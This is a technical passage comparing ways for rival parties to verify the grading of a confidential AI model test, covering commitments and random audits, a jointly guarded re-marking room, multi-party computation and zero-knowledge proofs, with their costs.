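The grading program can write a separate record for each question, with the question, the reference answer, the reply, the verdict and any reasoning the judge wrote. Before releasing the score, it commits to all 400 records and gives both sides the commitments. It encrypts and saves the records, and splits the key so that neither side can read them alone. If a party disputes the score, the two sides pick some records at random and open only those, in a guarded room.

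The access differs by party:

- The panel, with one expert from each side and one from a third country, reads the chosen records in full.
- The owner and the evaluator see the commitments and the number of wrong verdicts that the panel found.
- Nobody reads the other records.

The random draw has to come after the commitments. If the commitments themselves determine the sample, a cheater can prepare false records, see which ones the checkers would open, and keep changing the commitments slightly until the sample misses the false ones. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this attack on a system that checks random parts of a model's computation. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, so a cheater could make 80 a second. Their remedy is to register exactly one set of commitments before the random number exists. The parties to a private test could draw that number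 jointly, as they did to pick the judge.

By the same arithmetic as in the audit of the answer key, if 12 of 400 verdicts are wrong, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 3% of the time. The sample can be smaller if the dispute is about only one kind of error. An owner that suspects false passes needs to check only the replies that passed. If 240 replies passed and 12 of those passes are false, a sample of 60 has about the same chance of missing all 12.

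The panel can judge whether a verdict fits the transcript, but it can't tell whether the secret model wrote the reply. To check that, the parties would have to run the model again on the same question with the same settings. Opening 100 records also uses up a quarter of the evaluator's questions and shows three people 100 of the model's replies, some of which may describe a dangerous method that works. Control items reveal less, since the panel sees only spare questions.

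### Marking the replies again in a guarded room

Several proposals from 2026 avoid any chip that both sides would have to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes devices on a data center's outside links that hash everything entering or leaving. An inspector receives only the hashes and later picks some at random. The operator must then send the data behind them to a separate, secured group of computers for checking. With 3,200 such checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are.

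Their paper leaves the checking to other work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft about agreements between rival states, describes a room for this checking that holds at least three sets of computers from different suppliers. The inspecting side trusts one set, the operator trusts another and a third party trusts the last. All three repeat the same computation on the same data. Glass fiber splitters copy every outgoing signal to both sides, and nothing leaves the room until the three results agree. Each side needs to trust only its own computers and a few optical parts that it can examine under a microscope.

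AI chips are so complicated that even their buyer can't vouch for them. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer therefore gives the work to a fast chip but withholds the result that the operator claimed, so a rigged chip can't just repeat it.

For the 400-question test, the same design could check the grading as follows:

1. During the test, both sides receive commitments to the replies, the answer key and the verdicts.
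2. If a party disputes the score, the parties bring the encrypted replies, the answer key, the judge's files and its settings into the room.
3. Each set of computers checks these files against the commitments and marks the replies again. Cankaya has to rely on random samples because a data center handles millions of jobs a day, but 400 replies are few enough to mark in full.
4. The three sets compare their verdicts. If they agree, the room releases one bit, which shows whether the new verdicts match the old ones.

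A match would show that the agreed grader gives these verdicts on the committed replies, even if someone had broken the enclave's chip. It wouldn't show that the verdicts are right, because the judge would repeat its errors. The room could also run a second judge from another developer and release the number of replies on which the two disagree, but judges tend to make the same mistakes, so a low number would be only weak evidence that the verdicts are right.

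Grading adds a difficulty because both sides have secrets, whereas the inspector in Cankaya's draft has none to protect. In the 400-question test, the evaluator's computer would hold the owner's replies and the owner's computer would hold the answer key. The splitters help both sides, since neither computer can send a message that the other side doesn't see. The parties would also have to wipe or destroy all the memory before anyone takes a machine home.

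A computer could still leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, which stops the release, so Cankaya suggests agreeing on how many such failures to tolerate. A mismatch could come from fraud, a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit, and he considers it essential to agree on a procedure for telling these apart.

Nobody has built such a room. Cankaya published the draft so that experts could find its faults. He notes that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar approach in which a verifier repeats part of the work in a data center that both sides trust. They estimate that most of the methods in their survey need years of development. A single test would be an easier start than a treaty, because it would need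 only one room.

### Computing the score together

Secure multi-party computation protects both sides' secrets without a trusted chip or a guarded room, but it is slow. Rajore and colleagues needed 12.3 seconds per sample for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method moved about 199,000 gigabytes between the two computers for 5,153 samples, or 39 gigabytes per sample. The enclave transferred 25.5 gigabytes for the whole test, nearly all of it to load the model once.

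Those samples were only 100 tokens long. A judge that writes 300 tokens about each of 400 replies has to run 120,000 times, once per token, which would take 17 days at 12.3 seconds per run. The system also assumes that both parties know the model's architecture and run the agreed program faithfully. Rivals can't count on each other to run it faithfully. Some methods don't need that assumption, but Rajore and colleagues describe the systems that rely on it as the most efficient.

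Fixed rules are a much better fit. Suppose the secret model takes a multiple-choice test inside an enclave. For each answer, the enclave can split the letter into two random-looking numbers that reveal it only when combined, and send one number to each side. The two sides then jointly count the matches with the answer key, which takes 400 comparisons and some addition. The evaluator never has to load its answer key into the enclave, so a broken chip could leak the questions and the replies but not the key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* mentions a similar arrangement, in which the language model runs in an enclave and cryptography protects the adding-up of scores.

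### Proving a model's computation

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the agreed grader produced the score from the committed replies and the committed answer key, without revealing either. But whoever creates the proof has to know all the secrets, and in the 400-question test neither side does, so the enclave or the guarded room would have to create it. If someone broke the enclave's chip, the secrets could still leak, but a false score could no longer pass, because each side would check the proof instead of a signature.

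South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, produced early proofs of this kind for complete evaluations. Their largest language model had 250,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a useful judge. Proving that it had chosen a single token correctly took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. The time to create a proof grew roughly in proportion to the number of arithmetic operations in the model.

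Later systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. According to Cankaya, zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip for a 13-billion-parameter model that read 2,048 tokens. One pass of the model over a finished judgment can cover every word in it. If each transcript and its judgment fit within 2,048 tokens, and the proof also covered the choice of each word, one chip could prove all 400 judgments in about 89 hours, and ten chips could do it in about nine.

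That is practical for a test with legal consequences, but a judge of that size may be too weak to grade expert answers. Lim and Yong reached 70 billion parameters by proving only part of the computation. Their system divides a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 parts and commits to the values that pass between them. It then proves the first and last parts and three others chosen at random. This took about 21 minutes on a machine with two terabytes of memory, and checking took 46 seconds.

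The check covers little of the computation. A cheater who replaced the whole judge would almost certainly be caught, since nearly every part would be wrong. But altering only one of the 161 middle parts would be detected with probability 3 in 161, or 1.9%. A cheater who changed 12 verdicts this way, with a separate draw for each, would escape detection about 80% of the time. Lim and Yong don't claim zero knowledge, and the checker sees the prompt and the answer, so their system would expose the transcripts the parties want to hide.

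Proof systems also work with whole numbers, while graphics chips use rounded decimals, so Lim and Yong proved the computations of a whole-number version of each model. In their test on the smaller TinyLlama, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at about 85% of positions, which is low enough that their judgments could differ. The parties could avoid this mismatch by using the whole-number version as their judge from the start and testing it for errors and bias.

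*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a faster alternative that takes 12 milliseconds to check. It gains this speed by replacing some cryptographic guarantees with an assumption about how much the internal values of different models differ. Its proofs contain some of those values, which come from processing the secret reply, so it does not suit a confidential test either.

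### Why fixed rules are cheaper to prove

A proof of a multiple-choice grade would establish a statement like "I know 400 letters and 400 reference letters that match these commitments, and exactly 243 of the pairs are equal." To prove it, the program recomputes the 800 commitments, compares the 400 pairs and counts the matches. The proof does not need to cover how the model produced the letters.

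South and colleagues measure the size of a proof in constraints, the simple equations it has to satisfy. One of their models needed about 496,000 constraints and took 35 seconds to prove. Most of the work in proving a multiple-choice grade would probably be checking the commitments. If the whole proof needed as many constraints as that model, it would take about half a minute. Proving the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter judge would take longer, because the judge performs billions of multiplications for every token it reads or writes. At 388 seconds per judgment, proving 400 judgments would take 43 hours.

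Other fixed rules fall between these two. South and colleagues note that their method could prove that each output equals its label without revealing the outputs, but that grading a model's code would be much harder, because the proof would also have to cover running that code. A checker that parses formulas has a similar problem. A proof system usually has to fix the number of steps in advance, so every reply would take as much computation as the most complicated one the checker accepts. An evaluator who plans to use such proofs should ask for answers that are letters or whole numbers.

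The proof starts from the committed replies, so it can't show that the secret model wrote them. To check that, the parties would still rely on the enclave's attestation, or on a proof of the secret model's own run, which nobody has demonstrated for a frontier model.

### What each method proves, exposes and costs

The estimates are for a test with 400 replies. Expert hours assume three 15-minute readings of each transcript, and computing times are rough projections from published speeds.

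| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with commitments to replies, key and verdicts | The agreed grader ran, and these are the replies it received, if nobody has broken the chip or tampered with the running software | Nothing beyond the score | Very little |
| EVOLVE | Also that only the grader wrote the verdicts | Nothing beyond the score | Up to 3.7 times the running time in tests, and no support for graphics chips |
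| Control items | How often the grader's verdicts are right | Up to 200 replies to spare questions, read by a joint panel | 30 to 150 expert hours |
| Opening 100 random records | Whether the verdicts fit the committed replies | 100 real questions, answers and replies, read by a joint panel | 75 expert hours, and 100 questions that the evaluator should not reuse |
| Marking again in a guarded room | The agreed grader gives the same verdicts on the committed replies, even if the enclave's chip has failed | One bit, if the room holds | Three sets of computers and constant guards, in a design that nobody has built |
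| Multi-party computation, fixed rules | The score follows from the replies and the key that the two sides entered | Only the score | Probably seconds |
| Multi-party computation, 7-billion-parameter judge | The same, if both sides follow the protocol | The score and the judge's architecture | About 17 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof, multiple choice | The agreed rules give this score on the committed replies | Only the score, but the machine that creates the proof holds both secrets | Probably under a few minutes |
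| Zero-knowledge proof, 13-billion-parameter judge | The agreed judge gives this score on the committed replies | The same as for multiple choice | About four days on one chip |
| Lim and Yong's partial proofs, 70-billion-parameter judge | A few random parts of each judgment's computation are correct | The transcripts, to whoever checks the proof | About six days on one large machine |
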